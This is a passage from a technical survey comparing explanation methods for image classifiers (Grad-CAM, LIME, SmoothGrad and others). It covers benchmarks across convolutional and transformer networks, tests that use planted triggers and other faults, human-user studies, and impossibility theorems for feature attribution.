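Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applied 13 methods to eight networks, using the same 1000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each heatmap explained the class the network had predicted. ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network of the eight. Two of the methods need a transformer's attention values, so they cannot run on ResNet-50.

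Four of the other eleven methods are new to this report. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad computes the gradient's variance over such copies. GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

The table shows results on ResNet-50, except for the times, which are averages over all eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues computed the energy on the object only for some of the gradient methods and class activation maps.

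| Method | Pointing game | Energy on the object | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.770 | 0.138 | 31.9 |
| Gradient × image | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.905 | −0.001 | 22.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | – | 0.887 | 0.035 | 479.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 20.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 40.4 |
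| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | – | 0.963 | 0.034 | 32.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.273 | 0.229 | 26.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 24.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | – | 0.938 | 0.160 | 11,011 |
| RISE | 0.82 | – | 0.327 | 0.170 | 669.9 |
| LIME | 0.94 | – | 1.312 | 0.015 | 1488 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | – | – | – |

The pointing game hardly separates the better methods. The boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average, so even a random point usually lands inside one, and eight of the eleven methods score at least 0.92. The objects' exact outlines are a harder test. Grad-CAM's peak almost always falls inside the box, but 42 per cent of its energy lies off the object, partly because its coarse grid cannot follow an outline. LIME has no score on the harder test, so only the pointing game directly compares how well the two methods locate objects, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.98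 and LIME 0.94.

LIME's maps were the least stable on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues also tested which differences held across all eight networks, and one of the few that did was that LIME was less stable than RISE. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling rather than from the small changes to the image.

The gap in faithfulness estimate, 0.229 for Grad-CAM and 0.015 for LIME, is harder to interpret. Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues replaced every heatmap value with its absolute value. This didn't affect Grad-CAM, whose final ReLU had already removed negative values, but it made LIME patches that count strongly against the class as bright as patches that support it. The test also removed 448 pixels at a time, about 0.9 per cent of the image. Because all pixels in a LIME patch share one value, this would often split a patch at an arbitrary point. Across the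 eight networks, the differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

Grad-CAM took 26.5 milliseconds on average and LIME almost 1.5 seconds, about 56 times as long. Small differences in the table mean little, because implementation details must have affected the times: SmoothGrad computes several gradients but was faster than the method that computes only one. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the methods requiring more computation bring little practical gain, but their main comparison is between computation and pointing-game scores, which measure localisation rather than faithfulness.

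The benchmark does not include deconvolution or guided backpropagation, so it cannot be used to compare either method with Grad-CAM or LIME. The results of Samek and colleagues cannot provide this comparison either, because they come from different networks, images and measures.

### Why faithfulness correlation could not separate the methods

Across all methods and networks, the average faithfulness correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether any methods ranked consistently higher than others across the eight networks. The test gave p = 0.57, so differences at least this large would appear more than half the time if the methods were equally good.

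The benchmark's settings probably explain much of this. Each trial altered 224 randomly chosen pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and such scattered changes can hardly have affected the class score. Each image also had only 20 trials. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The benchmark's standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25, so the scores of single images look like chance.

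An average over 1000 images is much steadier, so there could still be real differences on a particular network. On ResNet-50, for example, Grad-CAM++ had the highest value, 0.054. The Friedman test covered only whether the methods' order was consistent across networks, and it found no evidence that it was. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, and larger groups of pixels or more trials might reveal differences between the methods.

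### From convolutional networks to transformers

The other seven networks are transformers or mixtures of transformer and convolutional parts. A transformer uses attention to update each patch of the image with information from others. The pointing-game scores of four methods show how much the results depend on the network:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
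| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by this score on each network and computed the rank correlation for every pair of networks. The correlation averaged 0.35 and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method that does well on a convolutional network is thus somewhat more likely to do well on a transformer, but there are large exceptions.

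Grad-CAM may have failed on the EfficientViT networks because it assumes that each cell in the last feature map mostly describes the part of the image beneath it. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that gives every cell information from the whole image. On 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's last features varied only about half as much from cell to cell as in Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows. Grad-CAM still produced a sharp peak on EfficientViT, but often in the wrong place.

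Grad-CAM++ also fails on ViT-B/16, where its max-sensitivity was 17.18, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. Its formula divides by a sum of higher derivatives, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that the terms of this sum can nearly cancel in ViT-B/16, where every patch can influence every other. Dividing by a number close to zero then magnifies any noise. In a repeat with 100 images, the median was 2.03 but one image reached 523, so a few extreme cases account for most of the average.

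LIME's scores stay between 0.80 and 0.94 on all eight networks, while Grad-CAM's range from 0.55 to 1.00. LIME doesn't rely on any assumption about feature maps that a new network design could violate.

The figure of 0.35 may understate how well rankings carry over. Several methods are within 0.01 or 0.02 of each other on ResNet-50, and chance can easily change their order. All 33 scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. This would be very unlikely with 1000 images but is exactly what 50 images would produce, so these scores may be less precise than they appear. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million weights, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of size from that of design. But none of this would explain a fall from 0.98 to 0.55.

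### Why recent tests disagree

Whether Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ does better depends on the measure. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured the overlap between the highlight and the object's box as a percentage of the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM++ scored 42.8 per cent and Grad-CAM 37.8 per cent. But Grad-CAM did better on deletion (0.361 against 0.372) and insertion (0.837 against 0.821), which they measured on 180 of the photographs. A broader highlight fills more of a large box, even if the extra area contributes little to the class score.

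Attention rollout, another example, combines a transformer's attention values across layers to estimate which patches reach the output. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it scored 0.64 on the pointing game with ViT-B/16, barely above chance, and had the lowest faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods. But Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found it much better than Grad-CAM. They trained four networks to recognise fault patterns on maps of silicon wafers and measured deletion with a fill of zero, where lower scores are better. A small vision transformer with attention rollout scored 0.211, while the other three networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

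The two studies used different images, networks and measures. On the wafers, changing only the fill, from zeros to a blurred copy of the image, reversed the order of the networks. Jia and colleagues had also paired different networks with different methods, so the original gap could have come from either. To check this, they applied RISE to all four networks. Every network scored about 0.1, which suggests that the gap came mainly from the methods. They conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the combination of network, method and fill, not on the method alone.

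RISE beat both attention rollout and Grad-CAM on the wafers, but this may be partly because the deletion test removes pixels in much the same way that RISE masks them to find the important ones. In the ResNet-50 results, RISE ties for last on the pointing game but ranks third on faithfulness estimate, which also removes pixels.

Some recent comparisons use no measure. Devireddy (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods*, applied LIME, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a method based on Shapley values to a ResNet-50, using seven photographs of animals. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the faces of the two dogs, and Devireddy took this as a sign that the network prioritises features such as the eyes and nose. The grid of a ResNet-50 is usually too coarse to separate an eye from the fur around it, so the maps support at most a claim about the face. Covering the eyes and measuring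 the change in the class score would have tested the more specific claim.

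## Tests with planted faults and with human users

Planted faults let researchers compare heatmaps with synthesised images, which deletion, the pointing game and similar measures cannot do. Researchers put a known fault into a network, show people the output of an explanation method, and count how many identify the fault. The output can be a heatmap, a synthesised image or a caption.

Some faults show only on unusual inputs. Suppose a faulty copy of the five-pixel network adds 10 × max(0, pixel 1 − 2) to the class score. In the usual image, (0, 2, 2, 0, 1), pixel 1 is 0, so the extra term is zero. The gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME with a fill of 0 give the same results as for the sound network. They could reveal the fault only on an image in which pixel 1 is above 2.

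Neuron visualisation does not need such an image. The best input for the faulty copy is (3, 0, 3, 0, 3), which scores 16 and has a bright pixel 1. But a search that starts from the usual image never brightens pixel 1, so it misses this input. Even a viewer who saw it might take it for a normal picture of the class, because it is one of several inputs that get the maximum score of 6 from the sound network.

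### Twelve triggers in a ResNet-50

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, worked with a ResNet-50 that contained 12 planted triggers, often called trojans or backdoors. Each trigger makes the network give a particular wrong ImageNet label:

| Type of trigger | Triggers and the labels they cause | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture somewhere in the photograph | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star (orangutan), strawberry (goose) | 92–98 |
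| Style: a texture that covers the whole photograph | Jaguar (vizsla), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans (ruler), wood grain (capuchin) | 82–100 |
| Natural object: an ordinary thing in the scene | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (cellphone), doughnut (spoonbill) | 31–43 |

Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one kind of photograph. The strawberry, for example, makes the network label a red wolf "goose" but does not do this with other animals. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, but nobody could identify the triggers from that drop.

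### Heatmaps of images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions, using photographs that already contained a trigger. They used only the patch triggers, because a patch has an exact location, and also tested a VGG-19 with the same patches. For 100 photographs, they computed the correlation between each heatmap and a map with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. An edge detector was the baseline.

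Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, the plain gradient and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues also included deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM among their 16 methods, but do not name either among those that beat it. They did not test plain Grad-CAM, so the result for Guided Grad-CAM may come from the guided backpropagation map that it multiplies by the Grad-CAM map.

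The scoring probably favoured occlusion and LIME, which give whole regions a single value and so suit a comparison with a solid square. A deconvolution picture has positive and negative values side by side along edges. These can average out to almost nothing inside the patch and give a correlation near zero, even if the picture is brightest in the right place. The edge detector is also a strong baseline, since a clownfish or an emoji has many edges. Denain and Steinhardt, in an updated version of *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), describe the same results more favourably, saying that most of the methods roughly located the trigger but could not beat a simple baseline.

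### Synthesised images and a thousand people

The second test was harder because nobody was given an image containing a trigger. Casper and colleagues compared nine methods that produce pictures of what might cause a given label. Four were versions of neuron visualisation. They targeted either the output unit for the label or ten inner units that strongly influence it. They built the image either from waves (the Fourier method) or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

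The other five came from research on fooling networks. Two, TABOR and adversarial patches, optimise a pattern that makes the network more likely to give other photographs the label. Two more do this with an image generator, which keeps the patterns recognisable. The last, SNAFUE, searches 265,457 patches of natural images for ones that affect the network similarly to synthetic patterns.

A thousand people took part, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the pictures from all of them. For every trigger, they looked at ten pictures per method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

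No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. SNAFUE and the two generator methods did best, and neuron visualisation of the output unit with the small network was also among the better methods. TABOR and both Fourier versions failed. The Fourier result is consistent with Fel and colleagues' finding that the method works poorly on many networks newer than GoogLeNet. The usefulness of neuron visualisation on this network therefore depended largely on how the image was built.

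Pictures of inner units were less informative than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that pictures of single inner units add distracting features. People who saw pictures from all nine methods did best, but their lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

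Multiple-choice questions can make a method look better than it is. Casper and colleagues suspect that some TABOR pictures, which were essentially noise, happened to resemble the right answer more than the alternatives. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than attribution methods with less information. The synthesis methods did have less information, but the two tests measured different things. The attribution test measured how well heatmaps matched a patch's location, while in the synthesis test people had to name a trigger. A direct comparison would also have to show people the heatmaps and ask them to name the trigger.

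### A competition to find secret triggers

The same network contained four more triggers, which the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One challenge was to beat the earlier record of 49 per cent on the 12 known triggers, and an entry by Yun's team did so. The other was to identify the secret triggers by any means. The secret triggers were everyday objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

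| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Patches of natural images | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Synthesised images for the output unit | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Synthesised images with captions | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A ranked list of words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | Patches from an image generator | 4 of 4 |

Prototype Generation is the closest of these methods to ordinary neuron visualisation. It optimises the pixels directly, with light regularisation and a reward for variety. Its developers found that maximising the class score tended to show the class's normal features and hide the trigger, as could happen with the faulty five-pixel network. They changed the objective to reduce the problem but did not eliminate it.

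Both entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a sound one. TextCAVs, for example, ranks words by how much more the class score responds to them in the faulty network than in an ordinary ImageNet network. This is sensible, but it requires a sound network for the same task. The teams also made the guesses themselves, so the results show what skilled researchers can find, not what a picture conveys to someone new to the method. Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find patch and natural-object triggers, but that style triggers remain hard to find.

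### Four kinds of bug

Many real faults are not triggers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests whether attribution methods can detect four other kinds of fault. The methods tested include LIME and deconvolution but not Grad-CAM.

The first fault was a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network still chose the matching label 97 per cent of the time. They used structural similarity to compare the heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the background. LIME scored 0.59, deconvolution 0.60 and the gradient 0.62, while random noise scored almost zero. They conclude that the methods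 identified the background. Scores for a network without this fault would make the conclusion more convincing, because a deconvolution picture that redraws the whole photograph marks the bamboo whether or not the network relies on it.

None of the methods was much help with wrong labels in the training data. When 10 per cent of the training images were mislabelled, their heatmaps looked much like those from a network trained on the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

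For the third fault, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the weight-randomisation check on a VGG-16 and this time included deconvolution. The pictures from deconvolution and guided backpropagation hardly changed when the higher layers' weights were randomised. Someone who used either method to check a damaged network might miss the fault.

The last fault was a mismatch between the network and its input, such as a picture of clothing given to a network trained on handwritten digits. Some heatmaps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing, but their pixel rankings were almost completely different, so a visual check could miss the difference. For LIME with the digit network, the rank correlation was −0.01.

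Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted labels and heatmaps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. They rejected the networks trained on wrong labels, giving median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The network with the spurious background got medians of 2 or 3 and a wider spread of ratings. Most people noticed that its heatmaps marked an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended it.

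### Cues that nobody has mentioned

The people who tested LIME on wolves and huskies could see snow in the photographs. A hidden cue is harder to find if the available images don't contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes changed its prediction to the class linked to the cue more than 85 per cent of the time.

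They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The first column below shows how closely the faulty network's heatmaps matched an ideal map of the tag on hand X-rays. The second shows the same for a sound network, which ignores the tag:

| Similarity to a map of the tag | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
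| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also partly marked it when the network didn't. Guided backpropagation did best on the faulty network but also gave the strongest false alarm on the sound one. All four methods did poorly with the blur, even when the testers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. The table gives their median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend":

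| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". Only the people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Those who saw SmoothGrad rated the network lower than those who saw no explanation, but their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. The study did not include LIME, Grad-CAM or deconvolution.

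Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the measurements behind this pessimistic result. They applied the same kind of similarity measure to artificial heatmaps and found that pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, while a perfect explanation scored 1. They propose training a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relies on the cue. For each of three cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple drawn shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. Given heatmaps, the second classifier was right 80 per cent of the time when the cue was a square in the corner, 83 per cent when it was a stripe and 72 per cent when it was noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

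Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a fault that people often miss. But the second classifier had learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same cue, whereas an engineer who has never heard of the problem would not know to look for a hospital tag.

### Sound and faulty networks side by side

If sound networks are available, one can check whether a suspect network's pictures look unusual beside theirs. Denain and Steinhardt did this with 24 faulty ResNet-50s and 12 sound ones that differed from one another only in their random training seed. They tested Grad-CAM, three other attribution methods and caricatures, a form of neuron visualisation that synthesises an image to activate a layer in the same pattern as a given photograph.

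They scored each picture by dividing its average distance from the sound networks' pictures by the average distance among those pictures. A method detected a fault if the faulty network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than every sound network's.

Ten of the networks had obvious faults, such as training on very noisy images, which usually lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs too. Every method detected at least nine of these. The subtle faults gave a different result:

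| Networks detected | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger (6 networks) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Class number printed in the corner (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| One class missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in training (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures found all the networks with triggers but only one of those trained with printed numbers, and integrated gradients did almost the reverse. This supports using several methods, though nobody could have predicted which would find which fault. Denain and Steinhardt point out that their test was easy, because networks without faults normally differ from each other in more than the random seed. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove much about a method, although failing it is strong evidence against one.

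They also tested whether the pictures looked most unusual on the images that the fault affects. The measure is the probability that an affected image gets a higher score than an unaffected one, so 50 per cent is chance. Grad-CAM reached 95 to 99 per cent for triggers but only 53 to 55 per cent for the printed numbers. Part of its success with triggers may come from the labels, because each heatmap explained the class the network had predicted, and a trigger changes the prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, since guided backpropagation depends little on the class and still scored 100 per cent.

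Together, the caricatures had detected every network with a trigger, but in this second test most did little better than chance at showing which images a network would get wrong.

### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed people pictures from CIFAR-10, each with the network's label and two explanations, and asked which explanation they preferred. The options included LIME, Grad-CAM++, a gradient heatmap and explanation by example, which shows the training images most similar to the picture, as measured in the network's last convolutional layer. Across this and three similar studies on text, sound and heart recordings, 455 people gave 4970 valid answers. For pictures, participants chose explanation by example in 89.6 per cent of the comparisons that offered it. For text, they preferred LIME's highlighted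 words.

These answers measure what people like but do not show whether the examples helped anyone understand the network, because no question had a right answer.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The first two were heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from extremal perturbation, which looks for small regions that keep the class score high. The third was a heatmap from a separate network that finds the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The fourth was the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

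| Correct decisions (%) | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The photographs in this table include many that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either set, and it was no better than a heatmap made without using the classifier. Similar images, the explanation that people liked best in the CIFAR-10 study, helped with ImageNet but made people worse at judging dog breeds, where a wrong breed can look almost identical to the right one.

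The results look better for heatmaps when the mix of photographs matches ordinary ImageNet. When the classifier accepted or rejected its own labels using a confidence threshold, it was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. But these heatmaps include the one that does not depend on the classifier, so some of the gain may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network.

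Nguyen and colleagues observed that a heatmap often highlights the main object whether or not the label is right. Such a map could be completely faithful to the network and still useless for checking the label. This may be why localisation scores correlated so weakly, at most 0.22, with whether people decided correctly.

Of eleven machine-learning experts, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68 per cent of the time, and the six who saw similar images were right 77 per cent of the time. The groups are too small to show whether the difference is real, but there is no sign that expertise makes up for the heatmaps' shortcomings.

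In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested nearly 1000 people on Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but without class names, and chose the one they thought was right. In one version of this task, they chose correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

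The ratings in the first task may be less reliable than the choices in the second. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people interpret vague rating scales differently, and that *HIVE* hides some of the information that networks with example-based explanations use. These objections mainly concern those networks, not Grad-CAM.

Kim and colleagues also found that participants preferred a network with explanations unless one without them was more accurate by 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. Participants had this preference even though the explanations were of limited use for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

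An explanation might still teach people how a network behaves in general. According to Kim and colleagues, Fel and others tested this by showing people example predictions with explanations, then asking them to predict the network's answer for a new image with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 paper reports that Alqaraawi and others found LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of a network but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new images.

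Fel reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps let real users identify biases in simple situations but were ineffective in complex ones. The thesis considers whether this is because networks rely on features too different from those people use, or because heatmaps reveal too little by showing only where the evidence is.

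## Choosing a method and dealing with disagreement

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, so a user who also wants to know what the network detected there needs another method. The choice starts with the question and then depends on access, resolution and the errors that each family tends to make:

| | Deconvolution | Activation maps | Neuron visualisation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which pixels produced this activation? | Where does a feature fire, or where is the evidence for a class? | What kind of input excites this unit most? | Which regions does the score depend on, compared with a given fill? |
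| Unit or class | Any unit; class pictures barely differ | Raw map: one unit. CAM and Grad-CAM: one class | Any unit, class or direction | Class |
| One image or all inputs | One image | One image | All inputs | One image |
| Access needed | Weights and activations | Feature maps, plus class weights or gradients for class maps | Weights | Scores only |
| Resolution | Single pixels | Cells of the chosen layer, 7 × 7 at the end of ResNet-50 | None, because the output is a new image | Patches, about 60 per photograph |
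| Main settings | Unit, layer, rule for the ReLU | Layer, method of weighting the maps | Regulariser, starting point | Segmentation, fill, kernel, number of copies |
| Typical error | Redraws the image's outlines whichever unit the user picks | Marks places that later layers ignore | Shows one strong input and hides the others | Reflects the fill or the random sample |

Users who cannot see inside the network can use only LIME and occlusion. For users with full access, resolution matters more, but a detailed heatmap can still be inaccurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists relatively high-resolution heatmaps as the main strength of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, but says both fail the sensitivity axiom. According to Sarpong and Commey, this axiom requires a non-zero value for every feature that changes the prediction. In the five-pixel network, the deconvnet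 gives pixel 3 a value of zero, although switching that pixel off doubles the class score.

### The five-pixel outputs side by side

All the outputs below come from the same weights. All but the last also use the same image, (0, 2, 2, 0, 1).

| Method | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution of the class score | (−1.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5, 1.5) | Pixels 2 and 5, equally |
| Pooled activation map of filter B | (4, 2) | Left cell |
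| CAM | (2, 1) | Left cell |
| LIME with a fill of 0 | 0.25 for pixels 1–3, 1.25 for pixels 4–5 | Right patch |
| LIME with the patch mean | 2 for pixels 1–3, 1.75 for pixels 4–5 | Left patch |
| Neuron visualisation of the class | (0, 3, 0, 0, 3), one of several best inputs | No ranking of the image |

CAM ranks the left first, by 2 to 1, while LIME with a fill of 0 ranks the right first, by 1.25 to 0.25. They disagree because of how the right-hand cell gets its value of 1. Filter A adds 3 because of the step up to pixel 5, and filter B subtracts 2 because of pixel 3, which is part of the bright bar on the left but is also in the right-hand cell's receptive field.

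When LIME switches off pixels 1–3, the left cell loses 2 but the right cell gains 1, so the score drops by only 0.5. If pixels 4–5 are already off, the score doesn't drop at all, which is why the left patch has a coefficient of only 0.25.

We can remove the overlap to check that it explains the whole disagreement. Suppose the right-hand cell took its value from position 4 alone, and so depended only on pixels 4 and 5. The CAM would then be (2, 2), and LIME would give each patch a coefficient of 1, which is the patch's CAM value divided by the number of cells.

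*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to read values for cells as values for the pixels beneath them. The textbook defends the practice as a rough guide because convolutional networks preserve information about location. In the five-pixel network, however, this reading puts the pixels in the wrong order for predicting the effect of removing them. The CAM and LIME calculations are both still correct. CAM divides the existing image's score among the cells that the last layer averages, while LIME estimates how the score changes when the pixels in a patch go dark.

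### Choosing a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods, including LIME, occlusion and the gradient, do the same thing in different surroundings. Each fits a simple model g to the network f around an image x₀:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

Here ξ is a random change to the image and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g after that change. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. LIME switches off random sets of regions, occlusion switches off one region at a time, and the gradient corresponds to vanishingly small noise.

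They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any model of the simple kind can achieve. However well g* fits in one neighbourhood of an image, there is another neighbourhood of the same image in which its largest error is at least d. They prove this by finding the input where g* does worst and choosing a neighbourhood of the image that includes that input. If the network is itself a model of the simple kind, d is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

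For example, with a fill of 0, LIME's linear model for the five-pixel network is −0.125, plus 0.25 if the left patch is on and 1.25 if the right patch is on. Its error is 0.125 on each of the four scores. If we use the same model to predict the scores with a fill of 1, its error is 1.875 for the copy with both patches off.

The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it could consist of images that no user would care about. An experiment with ordinary changes to the input is therefore more useful. Han and colleagues trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics and explained 100 of its predictions. When they tested the explanations by setting features to zero, LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best depended largely on the test,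 which is also a reason to distrust a single deletion score.

For continuous inputs such as pixels, Han and colleagues recommend the gradient or SmoothGrad, because these recover the weights of a linear network, while LIME and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the input. But the best method depends on the question. If a black pixel has a weight of 10, the gradient is 10 and LIME with a black fill gives 0. The gradient is useful to someone who might brighten the pixel, and LIME to someone who might remove what is there. Han and colleagues also point out an easily fixed flaw in LIME software, which normally fits the linear model to all the altered copies and keeps none back for testing. A good fit may therefore not carry over to new copies.

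### What an attribution can establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from an attribution how the network would respond if one feature changed. Their theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. A linear method treats features separately whenever the network does. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

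A complete method can give a pixel the same value in two networks that respond in opposite ways to a small change in its brightness. Suppose each network takes a single pixel as input, with a brightness of 2 and a baseline of 0. In network 1, the score equals the brightness. In network 2, the score rises to 3 at a brightness of 1, then falls to 2 at a brightness of 2. Both scores go from 0 to 2, so a complete method gives the pixel a value of 2 in both networks. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises the score of network 1 and lowers that of network 2.

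The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, and the class of possible networks must include functions with such bends, as ReLU networks do. Then no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. This is a worst-case result for the whole class, so it does not establish how well the methods work on networks that people actually train.

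Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images, then tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if brightening a pixel would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all came close to random guessing. The LIME result is weak evidence about its ordinary use on photographs, because this version treated every pixel as a separate feature and added random noise instead of switching patches off. It also fitted at least 784 coefficients to only 100 noisy copies.

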